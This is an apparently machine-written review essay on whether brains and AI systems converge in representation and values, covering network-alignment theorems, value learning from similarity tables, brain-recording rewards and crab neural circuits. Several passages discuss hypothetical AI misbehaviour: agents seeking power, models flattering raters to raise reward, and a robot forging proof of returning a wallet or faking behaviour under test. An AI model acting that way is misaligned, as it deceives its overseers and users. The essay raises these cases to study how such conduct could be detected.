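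Cao also argues, in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, that function restricts the hardware. Cao accepts functionalism but points out that the more complicated a causal role is, the fewer things can fill it. For example, brain cells use the molecule ATP both for energy and to send signals, so a substitute would have to work in both processes at the right speed. A green duplicate of the brain may be physically impossible, even though colour plays no part in thinking, because probably no set of green materials could do everything the brain does.

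Cao concludes that Putnam's bet looks much worse for whole minds than Putnam supposed. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about narrow abilities under restricted conditions, and cites the vision networks as relatively successful alternative realizations. Compassion includes noticing that a stranger looks upset, which may be a fairly narrow ability, but continuing to care about strangers through decades of hunger, tiredness and temptation probably involves much of the brain.

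### When matching layers means matching units

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn the principle into theorems about layered neural networks. Each layer calculates

z = Wh + b

where h is the output of the previous layer, W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. The layer then applies a nonlinear function to each unit's total separately. A common choice is ReLU, which passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

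They distinguish two ways in which a layer of network A can match a layer of network B. In weak alignment, an affine map turns A's activity into B's for every input in the task:

z_B = Tz_A + a

T is a table of weights, a is a list of constants, and the map must keep different activity patterns distinct. Linear prediction fits a map of roughly this kind. Strong alignment requires each unit in B to equal a single unit in A, except that the units may be in a different order and, in ReLU networks, may be scaled by a nonzero constant.

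Weak alignment seems much easier to achieve because it allows any mixture of units. Yamins and Nayebi prove that the difference largely disappears when two neighbouring layers are both weakly aligned and the task is hard. To see why, suppose A has two units, and B has one unit that holds their sum and another that holds the first minus the second.

| Input | A before ReLU | A after ReLU | B before ReLU | B after ReLU |
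|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 4, −2 | 4, 0 |
| Second | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Third | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |

The networks are weakly aligned before ReLU. After ReLU, A's second pattern is still halfway between its first and third, but B's is not. Affine maps preserve halfway points, so no affine map can turn A's outputs into B's. ReLU has put a kink in B's response where A has none. If the next layer uses that kink, the two networks will not be weakly aligned there either. To stay weakly aligned both before and after ReLU, the networks must have their kinks in the same places, which means they must have matching units.

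This argument works only for units that the task really uses. The inputs must push such a unit both above and below zero, and the next layer must respond to it. Yamins and Nayebi therefore measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of used units with which a layer can reach the required accuracy. If A's layer has d units, then

share of A's units with a match in B ≥ m/d

If a layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 80, at least 80% of the layer's units must have a match. An easy task that requires only five units guarantees a match for 5%.

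### How agreement spreads backwards

That theorem assumes that two neighbouring layers already agree. Another result assumes agreement only at the last layer, and builds on a pattern that Imran Thobani and colleagues found in networks trained to classify the same photographs from different random starting points. The networks nearly agreed, up to a linear map, before each nonlinear step, diverged after it, and agreed again at the next layer. Thobani's group called this "zippering".

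Yamins and Nayebi prove that, under certain conditions, two networks that produce the same output must also match at every earlier layer. A network computes each output by passing signals from the layer before through a nonlinear function and taking a weighted sum of the results. If two networks produce the same output, their two sums describe the same function. The kinks in that function come from the signals being summed, so the signals in one sum must match those in the other. Those signals are themselves computed from weighted sums in the layer before, so the same argument applies to each earlier layer.

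Two different sums can produce the same function, for instance when units cancel out. The theorem therefore requires each layer to be minimal, which roughly means it has no redundant units. The exceptions that remain among minimal networks take up zero volume in the space of possible weights, so random weights would almost never be among them.

Real networks agree only approximately, and Yamins and Nayebi give a bound for that case:

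share of matching units ≥ 1 − e²L² / ((1 − θ)²d)

Here e is the disagreement at the last layer, θ is how closely two units must agree to count as a match, and L is the largest factor by which the disagreement can grow when traced back to an earlier layer. Suppose d is 100, θ is 0.9, e is 0.05, and the disagreement can double with each layer back. Three layers back, L is 8 and at least 84% of the units must match. Five layers back, L is 32 and the bound is below zero, so it no longer guarantees that any units match. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated the growth factors for real networks.

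### Do brains and large models meet the conditions?

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that minimal solutions to hard enough tasks are probably bound to converge, but they leave open whether brains are minimal. They speculate that evolution favoured minimal brains because spare neurons waste energy. Bertram and colleagues found that a small share of a mouse's neurons can stand in for the rest under RSA, which gives some reason to doubt that brains are minimal, although the other neurons may do things that RSA misses.

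Yamins and Nayebi argue that large AI models do not necessarily have idle units just because they have an enormous number of weights. Language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that they use the added capacity. This evidence is indirect, and Yamins and Nayebi suggest checking it by removing units or retraining narrower networks. Their theorems extend to parts of the transformer, the design behind most language models, but units need not match in its residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results.

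Training does not choose weights at random, so it could also lead networks to the exceptional weights that the theorem does not cover. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to expect this, but they have not ruled it out.

Experiments suggest that difficulty matters. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Ann Huang and colleagues on networks whose activity feeds back into itself. When the tasks were harder, networks with different starting points developed more similar activity over time, even though their weights became less similar. Easy tasks can lead to different solutions. Bertram and colleagues' networks could read digits in more than one way, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents could find a yellow line in more than one way. Neither result contradicts the theorems, because the tasks were simple and the networks probably had capacity to spare. But developers who rely on convergence would need to know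 that their task is hard in the relevant respect, and nobody has a standard way to measure that.

### Eight categories instead of a thousand

*Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) complicates the claim that hard tasks make networks resemble brains. Mehta and Bonner trained hundreds of networks on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, but replaced the usual 1,000 categories with between 2 and 64 much broader classes. To make these classes, they found the direction in which an existing network's representations of the photographs varied most. They split the photographs at the midpoint of that direction, then split them again along the direction with the next most variation, and so on. Three splits gave eight classes, so each label carried at most three bits of information, compared with about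 ten for the usual labels.

Mehta and Bonner compared the new networks, which were trained from scratch, with brain scans of eight people, recordings from two macaques and 4.7 million judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. Using RSA, they found that networks trained on as few as eight classes matched the higher visual areas of both species at least as well as networks trained on 1,000 categories. The eight-class network also matched the human judgements better than every other model they tested, including CLIP, and it beat the 1,000-category network on 82% of 1,854 object concepts. Even networks trained on only 10,000 photographs matched the judgements better than a 1,000-category network trained on the full set.

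Mehta and Bonner also made eight classes by hand, because the broad labels might have passed on what the existing network had learned from a harder task. They based these classes on whether an object is natural or artificial, large or small, and usually indoors or outdoors. A network trained on them matched the brain scans about as well as the 1,000-category network did, and it matched the human judgements better.

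By Cao and Yamins's definition, sorting images into 1,000 categories is harder than sorting them into the handmade classes, because each category belongs to one class, so any system that can name the category can also name the class. The 1,000-category network was nevertheless not the most brain-like, which contradicts the simple rule that harder training always makes networks more brain-like. But the result doesn't refute the principle, which predicts that systems resemble each other when they solve the same hard task. The principle doesn't imply that human vision evolved to separate ImageNet's categories, and sorting a million varied photographs into eight classes is still far harder than telling a circle from a square. Mehta and Bonner also compared their networks with people and monkeys, whereas the principle makes a prediction about how closely the networks would resemble one another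 as well.

The kind of distinction mattered more than the number of classes. When Mehta and Bonner based the classes on raw pixel values, which reflect things like brightness and contrast, the networks matched the higher visual areas less well than an untrained network did. They mention dopamine signals and feedback from the amygdala as possible sources of broad categories in the brain. If they are right, what an animal needs may shape how it sees. Even so, a machine that sees the same way might not have the same needs.

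### What competence forces an agent to know

The theorems about layers say little about agents that act over time. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asks what must be inside an agent that does well at a range of tasks. Each task in his proofs amounts to a bet on what will happen after a given series of actions. Suppose a robot has to bet on whether it will find a wallet's owner at the address on his card. The chance is 80% if he has not said he was moving and 20% if he has, and the two cases are equally common. A robot that remembers what he said can win 80% of its bets. One whose memory does not separate the cases will win half, however it bets, so its shortfall is

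1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375

A robot with a smaller shortfall must be keeping track of what the owner said. Nayebi extends this argument to prove that competent agents need memory and a predictive model of the world. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests and remember nothing beyond what the tests require, their memories must match, except in how each agent labels the contents.

Nayebi also shows that an agent needs a lasting internal variable when different conditions call for opposite bets. He compares such variables to emotions. An animal that must act differently in danger and in safety would need something that works a little like fear. But the proof does not determine what counts as danger, so a robot might use its variable to track threats to its battery.

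The results cover only what the tests measure, and the agent receives its goals from outside. A robot whose goal is to return wallets and one whose goal is to avoid the wallets' owners both need to predict where the owners will be. Learning to do their tasks well may therefore lead both robots to represent the world in the same way without giving them the same goals.

### Does any task force a reward function?

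Under the zippering theorem, two agents can represent the world in the same way and still have opposite values. If we reverse the sign of every weight and constant in the last layer of a network that picks the highest-scoring outcome, the altered network will pick the outcome the original scored lowest. The last layers of the two networks are still weakly aligned, because multiplying by −1 is an affine map, and all the earlier layers match, as the theorem predicts.

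If the original task is to choose as a kind person would, the altered network fails it, so the task does force the right scores. But then the designers have already put human values into the definition of success. For convergence to produce human values without such help, there would have to be a task whose definition doesn't include those values but that only agents with them could do.

Staying alive may be a task that pushes different systems toward some of the same values. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces values to the fact that living things must constantly maintain themselves or die. Natural selection has eliminated animals that didn't care about finding water when they were thirsty. The same pressure would give a self-maintaining robot preferences, but for electricity and spare parts. Heylighen does not think language models have such drives. He argues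 that they absorb human values from text along with knowledge, and that no intelligence could work separately from its values, because it would have too many possibilities to consider and no sense of which were relevant. This is a good argument that a capable agent needs some values, but it doesn't show that those values must be kind, since swindlers can also judge well what is relevant.

Cooperation is a more promising candidate for producing shared values. Agents that live together have to predict one another, keep agreements and deal with cheats. If only a few arrangements meet these demands, capable machines might arrive at something like human honesty and fairness, much as different lineages evolved fins independently. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, considers it possible that AI could come to share human morality through such convergence. But she argues that the convergence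 would fail if people used moral norms to control autonomous machines, because the machines would not want to preserve those norms.

Cooperation may have many solutions. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that even a very capable agent can't solve it alone. Each agent's best choice depends on what the others do, and usually many patterns of behaviour are stable once established, some much better than others. They imagine competing AI systems that make phantom restaurant bookings for their users, which leads restaurants to overbook. Each system meets its own objective perfectly, but hundreds of people go without dinner. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which two agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. They end up either always defecting or reliably cooperating,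 depending partly on their initial assumptions about each other. There is also more than one solution in nature. Ants cooperate on a huge scale, presumably without the compassion that motivates some human cooperation.

Even if every capable agent had to cooperate with others, it could do so without caring about them. Sekatskaya's own proposal is a contract that people and machines would each have reason to keep because they benefit from it. Such a contract could produce very good behaviour without shared values, but a machine that no longer needed people might lose its reason to keep it.

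AI researchers most often expect agents to converge on goals that are means to other ends. Power is the usual example, because it helps with almost anything an agent might want. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in this idea but argues that it may not help much with prediction, since we often can't say which option gives an agent more power without knowing its final goals. The idea is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of getting nearly absolute power. Converging on such goals could make machines more dangerous to people, because two agents that need the same power station for different purposes have a reason to fight over it.

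## Does representing the world as humans do help an AI learn human values?

A machine that represents the world as people do may still have different goals, but it might learn human values more easily from a teacher. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this idea in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They imagine a robot assistant that learns one person's values from feedback. If it steals a sweet and its owner scolds it, it should avoid worse thefts too. Whether it does depends on which actions it represents as similar to stealing a sweet.

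### How a learner can draw the wrong lesson

Suppose a teacher scores actions from −3 (very bad) to 3 (very good). She tells a robot that keeping a stranger's wallet scores −2 and that returning a borrowed umbrella scores 1. The robot then has to guess her score for keeping a borrowed umbrella. If the two taught actions have nothing in common, a simple learner can weight each known score by how similar that action is to the new one:

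guess = s₁y₁ + s₂y₂

Each y is a score available to the robot, and each s is a similarity between 0 and 1. The teacher groups actions by what somebody does, while the robot groups them by the object involved.

| Whose similarities | Similarity to keeping the wallet | Similarity to returning the umbrella | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's | 0.8 | 0.1 | −1.5 |
| The robot's | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

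The robot remembers both lessons perfectly and still concludes that keeping the umbrella is fine.

Wynn and colleagues use a more general formula that also allows for similarity between the taught actions, so that the learner doesn't count two nearly identical lessons twice. If the new action is equally similar to two taught ones, the formula becomes

guess = s(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + t)

where s is the similarity between the new action and each taught one, and t is the similarity between the taught ones. Suppose the known scores add up to −2, s is 0.5 and t is 0.25. The guess is then −0.8. Overestimating s by 0.25 moves the guess to −1.2, while overestimating t by the same amount moves it only to about −0.67. A learner therefore suffers more from misjudging how new actions relate to familiar ones than from misjudging how familiar ones relate to each other.

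This derivation compares the robot's guess with the guess that the teacher's similarity judgments would produce, which may differ from her actual opinion. She might see borrowing an umbrella and stealing one as very similar in most respects but score them very differently. Sharing her sense of similarity helps the robot only if she usually gives similar scores to actions she finds similar.

### Simulated agents with corrupted tables

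Wynn and colleagues first tried the idea on simulated agents. They gave each of 50 imaginary actions a morality score and built a table in which actions with close scores counted as similar. At each step, an agent chose one of ten randomly drawn actions, received roughly that action's score, and updated its guesses about the scores. The researchers then corrupted the table by giving some actions random scores and recalculating the similarities. They ran more than 2,300 experiments with three learning methods.

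Agents with more accurate tables did better. Across the three methods, a table's accuracy correlated with the agent's average reward at 0.65 to 0.75 and with its number of immoral actions at −0.70 to −0.80. This was nearly inevitable, because the researchers had built the correct table from the same scores the agent was trying to learn. It is more informative that agents with badly corrupted tables did worse than a method that ignored similarity and learned about each action separately.

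### Fifty actions and twenty language models

For the main experiment, Wynn and colleagues adapted 50 short descriptions of actions from ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios. The actions ranged from stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper to paying for a cup of coffee. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were, which gave more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. Another 200 people rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten qualities, such as morality, honesty or difficulty, with 20 people rating each quality.

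The researchers then obtained similarities from 20 language models. For 16 of them, they measured the distance between each model's internal encodings of the descriptions. They asked the other four, all versions of OpenAI's GPT, how related each pair was. The models' tables correlated with the human table at between 0.063 and 0.396. GPT-4 had the highest correlation, which was still modest.

A simple learning program used each model's table without changing it. It had 1,000 turns to learn from 25 of the actions, with the average human rating as its reward. It then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each model and calculated the correlation between the program's average reward and the similarity of the model's table to the human one.

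| Quality rated | Learning | Test | Test, using only similarities between taught and new actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.631 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.771 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.598 | 0.747 |
| Social status | 0.131 | 0.55 | 0.732 |
| Compassion | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.691 |
| Popularity | 0.235 | 0.453 | 0.623 |
| Honesty | 0.075 | 0.405 | 0.601 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.353 | 0.573 |
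| Enjoyability | 0.311 | 0.225 | 0.496 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.241 | −0.063 |

The last column fits the derivation. For morality, the correlation was 0.77 when the researchers compared only similarities between taught and new actions, but 0.497 when they compared only similarities among taught actions.

Difficulty was the exception, as more human-like tables did not help the program predict how hard people would find new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on each person's abilities. People may also rarely consider difficulty when they judge how alike two actions are, in which case a human-like table would contain little information about it.

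The evidence that human-like tables made learning safer is more mixed. In the test, programs with more human-like tables chose fewer actions that people had rated below 50 for morality (a correlation of −0.691). During learning, however, they chose slightly more of them (0.139), and the same happened with compassion, integrity and loyalty. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra bad choices were mostly rated just below 50, and that these programs made far fewer severely bad ones.

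The statistics also look stronger than they are. Wynn and colleagues report that nearly all these correlations are significant at p < 0.0001. A correlation of 0.131 across 20 models could not reach that level, so they seem to have counted each run separately. But all 100 runs for a model used the same table, so the sample is 20 tables. The larger correlations in the test would probably remain significant if each table were counted once, but several of the small ones from the learning phase might not.

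A further experiment gives better evidence that the human-like tables caused the improvement. The researchers gradually moved each model's table towards the human one, and the program's performance improved for every model.

### Rewarding the length of a sentence

As a control, Wynn and colleagues rewarded the program for choosing actions with long descriptions. They also made a table in which two actions were similar if their descriptions were about the same length. Bad choices are those that scored below 50 out of 100, counted over 1,000 turns.

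| Similarities based on | Reward based on | Average reward in learning | Bad choices in learning | Average reward in test | Bad choices in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | Morality | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| Length | Morality | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |
| Human ratings | Length | 70.2 | 72 | 48.3 | 476 |
| Length | Length | 80.4 | 31 | 44.3 | 531 |

Human similarities were much better for learning about morality, while length similarities were better for learning about length during the learning phase. In the test, the length table was slightly worse than the human one even for predicting length, which Wynn and colleagues attribute to which actions happened to fall into each half. The control shows that human similarities don't improve every kind of learning. But length makes a very weak comparison, since it is almost unrelated to whether an action is right. A harder comparison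 would use an information-rich table organised in a non-human way.

### Do the similarity ratings already contain moral judgments?

The survey asked people only how similar two actions were, without saying in what respect. Someone comparing stealing a quarter with refusing to pay a taxi driver might well call them similar because both cheat somebody. If many people did this, the human table, like the simulated one, would contain part of the answer the program was supposed to learn.

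The choice of actions makes this more likely. All 50 came from the part of ETHICS about justice, so their fairness was often their most striking feature. Fourteen begin with "Demand" and nine with "Refuse", and most of those are unreasonable, such as demanding a private jet from one's neighbours. Even grouping the actions by their first word would capture some moral information. People who rate an action as dishonest will also usually rate it low for integrity, so the ten qualities probably don't provide ten independent confirmations.

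Researchers could check this directly with the existing data. They could use differences in moral ratings to predict the similarity ratings, subtract those predictions from the similarity ratings, and run the experiment again. If the remaining similarities still helped, the way people classify actions in general would be useful for learning their values. If not, the experiment would show only that a learner who already knows which actions people consider morally alike needs fewer lessons about which ones are wrong.

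The narrower result would still be useful to engineers, because a system that had absorbed human moral categories from text could learn a particular person's values from little feedback. But the result would be weaker evidence that human-like perception, or a good match with human visual cortex, makes values easier to acquire.

### Can a frozen table stand in for a modern model?

Wynn and colleagues fixed each table to isolate its effect, but a modern language model can change its representations as it learns, and it has already learned a great deal about morality before a user gives it any feedback. In another experiment, nine chat models played the same game directly. Each read a list of past actions and rewards, then picked the next action. The models' similarity to humans had a correlation of only 0.1 with their average reward and −0.16 with their number of immoral actions. Most of them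 averaged less than one immoral action, so there was little room for improvement. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would presumably do even better.

Direct replications are hard to find, but Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, study a closely related question in models whose representations can change. They took 66 values from the document that Anthropic uses to describe how its model Claude should behave. They trained separate copies of four base models on 49 of these values, one at a time, and measured how each copy's support for the other values changed. If a copy's support for honesty rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after training on kindness, the effect is

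(0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5

because the training closed half of the remaining gap.

The group then tried to predict these effects before training. They recorded a model's internal activity during answers that supported a value and answers that opposed it, and represented the value as the difference between the two averages. The similarity between two such representations predicted how much training on one value would affect the other, with a correlation of about 0.45 for the best methods. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave a correlation of only 0.05.

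This supports one part of the derivation, that lessons spread according to the learner's own sense of similarity. It also suggests how lessons could spread in ways developers would not expect from a list of values. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. However, a correlation of 0.45 leaves a lot unexplained. Liu and colleagues also did not compare the models' representations with human ones, so their results cannot show whether a more human-like model would generalise more as people do.

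A learner may also learn some values more easily than others. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports that language models adapt more easily to users who put the welfare of others first than to users who value their own success. The researchers' methods improved the match for all kinds of values, but some remained harder to match. The learning program that Wynn and colleagues used did not favor some values over others in this way, which is another reason for caution in applying their results to chat models.

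### Training AI on brain recordings

If human-like representations help, engineers might try to derive them directly from brain data. Mineault and colleagues suggest this could teach an AI the steps behind a decision as well as its outcome. They think brain data could be especially useful for moral judgment and for motives people may hide, such as malice.

The method has had some success for hearing. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) describes how it works. Researchers play recordings to a person in a brain scanner and to a speech model. They add a layer that uses the model's output to predict the person's brain activity, then adjust the layer and much of the model to reduce the squared error. Mineault and colleagues report that, in the earlier work that introduced it, this training made three families of speech models better at tasks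 that depend on meaning.

The one direct attempt to improve language models' moral judgment with brain scans failed. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) trained several small models on scans of people rating how wrong the actions in short scenarios were, on moral questions from ETHICS, or on both. Adding the scans did not make the models more accurate on the moral questions or better at predicting new brain activity. The largest model's score for predicting brain activity was 0.271 before any of this training and 0.273 after training on both. The models predicted activity in regions linked to moral reasoning no better than in visual regions, which served as a control.

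This is weak evidence against the approach in general. Even the largest model had under a billion parameters, and Mineault and colleagues suggest that Karpov and colleagues may have had too little data and recommend recording each person for at least ten hours. They also point out that researchers could ask people questions instead. Speech conveys about 39 bits per second, while the best brain-reading results they list are about 13 for implanted electrodes and 7 for scanners. Brain recordings are therefore worth making mainly when they reveal something that people can't or won't say.

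Other researchers use brain signals as feedback. When people see a mistake, electrodes on the scalp pick up a characteristic response. Suzie Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, trained a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles, with a reward that included

1 − probability that the observer saw an error

The arm learned about as well as with a detailed reward hand-written by programmers. But the brain signals came from an existing dataset in which 12 people had watched a real robot, so nobody was reacting to the simulated arm. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports less consistent results. The arm in that study succeeded in 22% of attempts without brain signals, 37% with the best weighting of the signals, and 14% with the heaviest weighting. The results varied so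 widely that these differences could be partly chance.

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) had ten people judge computer-generated images while wearing electrodes. Their best program used the signals to identify correctly, about 81% of the time, whether a person was satisfied. If the person seemed dissatisfied, the system rewrote its instructions and made another image. The image generator and the language model did not change, so neither learned anyone's values. The system mainly benefits people who cannot easily speak or type, because others could convey roughly the same information by pressing a button.

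### Rewarding an AI with signals of value

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes going further and recording the regions that seem to assign value, including the orbitofrontal cortex. Developers already train language models on people's ratings of their answers. Donoso would add a signal from the rater's brain, so that training increased

r + αB − β log(π / π₀)

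Here r is the usual reward based on ratings, B is the brain signal, and α sets how much B counts. The last term helps keep the new model's probabilities for its answers, π, close to the original model's, π₀. Since nobody could scan a person's reaction to every answer, a second model would learn to predict B. Donoso only proposes this method and doesn't test any algorithm.

Donoso counts it as an advantage that some of these signals are automatic. For learning values, this could be a drawback, because an automatic signal may reflect the temptation to keep the cash in a lost wallet rather than the considered wish to return it. A flattering answer might also raise the signal more than an honest one. A model trained to increase the signal could learn to give whatever answers raise it, much as existing models learn to please their raters.

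A single number also leaves out most of what makes brain data promising. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, an observer could identify Alice's goal by following how she reached her decision, which would require recordings of the intermediate steps. Mineault and colleagues outline a method closer to this, in which a language model would predict brain activity as part of its reasoning and use the prediction to choose its words. They also suggest recording people playing games that require cooperation and an understanding of others. As of their 2024 review, nobody had used brain data to improve an AI in a way that clearly mattered for safety.

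### The skilled swindler

Even if these methods worked perfectly, they might only make an AI better at predicting what people value. A skilled swindler can predict this too. He knows his victim values loyalty and hates to seem ungrateful, and he uses this knowledge to take her savings.

Reversing the sign of every score in the formula behind the similarity experiments leaves the similarities unchanged. A human-like table of similarities would therefore help a program find the actions people consider worst just as quickly as the ones they consider best. Wynn and colleagues' program chose moral actions because the researchers used moral ratings as its reward, and the table helped it learn to do so faster.

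*Personalized Alignment* acknowledges a practical version of this problem. A system that can adapt to a user's values can also use those values to persuade the user, and according to the paper, changing the method cannot remove this risk. Language models are especially hard to judge because a model has to represent honesty well to write dialogue for either an honest character or a liar who wants to seem honest.

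Here, an agent holds a value if the value helps to set its goals as well as informing its predictions. Liu and colleagues come closest to testing this. They draw on the psychologist Milton Rokeach's description of values as standards that guide action and show most clearly when challenged, so their tests make a model choose between two values in thousands of imagined situations. In another test, they trained models on sets of six values, inserted text opposing those values into the conversation, and checked whether the model returned to them. Models resisted better when the six values had similar internal representations (a correlation of 0.43). This is evidence of stable behavior under pressure, but the models had nothing at stake in their choices, and a model that had learned to play a consistent character could do equally well.

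Better tests would separate what people value from what earns their approval. A household robot that has found a wallet might face these:

| Test | If it cares about the owner | If it only uses its knowledge of what people value to win approval |
|---|---|---|
| It can forge proof that it returned the wallet | It still looks for him | It forges the proof if that is easier |
| It gave the wallet to the wrong man, who thanked it | It tries to get the wallet back | It moves on to its next task |
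| Researchers strengthen its representation of the owner's distress | It searches harder | It may just apologise more convincingly |

A robot that suspected it was being tested could fake the right behaviour in the first two cases. The third is harder to fake because the researchers change something inside the robot. But they would first have to find the right representation, and they would also have to check how the robot uses it, since a swindler also considers his victim's feelings when he makes his plans.

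## Do the physical details of the brain affect what a person wants?

Researchers can strengthen a signal in a simulated robot by changing a number, but in a person they would have to change something physical, such as how readily a group of neurons fires. Marr assigned such details to the implementation level, and most of the proposals in the brain-inspired safety roadmap leave them out. Leaving them out could be a mistake if they affect what people want. Some of the most thorough evidence that physical details can matter comes from research on the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. More direct evidence about human wants comes from a side effect of drugs for Parkinson's disease.

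### Twenty million lobster circuits

In crabs and lobsters, a cluster of neurons drives the stomach muscles. Three kinds of cell fire in bursts, always in the same order, a pattern called the pyloric rhythm. Eve Marder's laboratory at Brandeis University has used this circuit to find out how precisely the parts of a nervous system have to be tuned. The circuit suits the question because it is small and researchers know its wiring.

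Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simplified the circuit to three model neurons joined by seven synapses, the junctions through which neurons influence one another. They used five versions of two of the neurons and six of the third, and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths. The weakest had no effect, while the strongest pinned the receiving cell's voltage in place. That made

5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000

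different circuits, and they simulated every one.

About 20% of the model circuits fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter standard. A circuit passed only if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the length of each cell's burst, were within the normal range in recordings from 99 lobsters. Even so, 452,516 circuits passed, or 2.2% of the total. They included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses could have any of the strengths tested. The seventh was almost always weak, as it is in real animals.

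Marder (2023), in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, reports that a given property of the same neuron can also differ two- to sixfold between real crabs. This mildly supports multiple realizability, although Polger and Shapiro might count it as ordinary variation within a kind. Prinz and colleagues suggest that an animal may regulate the whole circuit's performance and let its individual parts vary fairly freely.

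### What heat and acid reveal

Crabs whose circuits look alike in cool conditions can differ in hot ones. A neuron fires because several electrical currents flow through its membrane in a particular balance, and heat affects each current by a different amount. Alonso and Marder (2020), in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, describe the effect with the factor

R = Q^((T − 10)/10)

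Suppose two currents balance each other at 10°C, and for every ten-degree rise one doubles while the other grows by a factor of 1.2. At 25°C the first is about 2.8 times as large as it was and the second about 1.3 times, so they no longer balance.

Crabs tolerate temperature changes surprisingly well. Marder describes recordings in which the rhythm sped up as the temperature rose from 7°C to 23°C but kept its order. At higher temperatures it became irregular and broke down, in a different way in each animal.

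Acidity had a similar effect. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis*, bathed the stomach circuit in increasingly acidic or alkaline salt water, starting from a normal pH of 7.8. The rhythm generally survived between pH 6.1 and 8.8. At the extremes of 5.5 and 10.4, some circuits kept working, while others weakened or fell silent. The circuit that drives the crab's heart responded differently from the stomach circuit.

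A crab's past also left differences that ordinary tests did not detect. The stomach circuits that Marder's laboratory studied in 2006 and 2016 had stopped working by 31°C, but those it studied in 2012 and 2021, when the sea had been warmer, still had a robust rhythm at that temperature. All the animals looked normal at 11°C, the laboratory's usual temperature.

Haley and colleagues infer that the animals probably differed under stress because their cells and synapses had different settings, which fits the simulations. But a stomach rhythm isn't a motive, and its breakdown doesn't amount to a new goal. The crab results are more relevant to testing, because two systems can match on every measurement made in normal conditions and still contain differences that matter later.

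### Copying the circuit without the crab

The same behavior can occur without living cells. Alonso and Marder built 36 computer models of the circuit, each of which produced a normal rhythm at 10°C. For each model, they found several sets of temperature sensitivities that preserved the rhythm up to 25°C. At higher temperatures, models broke down in different ways, as the crabs had. One could therefore say that the crabs differed only in the parameters of an algorithm, and that software with the same parameters would fail in the same way.

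The crab experiments don't contradict this reading, but it gives engineers less freedom than it seems to. A program that only made three cells fire in turn would reproduce the rhythm but none of its breakdowns. To reproduce those, Alonso and Marder had to specify 31 conductances, which set how strong the currents can be, and 24 temperature sensitivities. They describe finding suitable values at random as virtually impossible. These details look like implementation when we describe the rhythm, but they are part of the algorithm when we describe a single cell, so a faithful copy has to reproduce the cell as well as the rhythm.

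### Drugs that make people gamble

Parkinson's disease gradually destroys neurons that supply dopamine, which makes movement slow and stiff. Patients can take levodopa, which turns into dopamine in the brain, or a dopamine agonist, a drug that activates dopamine receptors directly. Some patients who take agonists develop impulse control disorders, in which they gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively.

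In *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed 411 Parkinson's patients for an average of 3.3 years, 306 of whom had no impulse control disorder at the start. The American Academy of Neurology's press release about the study, *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018), also gives yearly rates.

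| Among patients with no disorder at the start | Had taken an agonist | Had never taken one |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share who develop one within five years | 51.5% | 12.4% |
| New cases per 1,000 patients per year | 119 | 26 |

The second column is uncertain because only 55 of the 411 patients had never taken an agonist. The five-year share for such patients could plausibly be from 4.8% to 30%. The patients were also fairly young for people with Parkinson's, which may have raised the rates. *Trait Impulsivity as a Feature of Parkinson's Disease Treatment and Progression* cites lower figures from a study called DOMINION, in which 14.0% of patients on an agonist without levodopa had a disorder, compared with 7.2% of those on levodopa alone.

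Nobody assigned the drugs at random, so the patients who took agonists may have differed in other ways. But the risk rose with both the dose and the length of treatment, and Corvol and colleagues found no strong link with levodopa. The disorders also faded after patients stopped taking agonists, and half of the 30 patients the researchers followed were free of the problem within a year.

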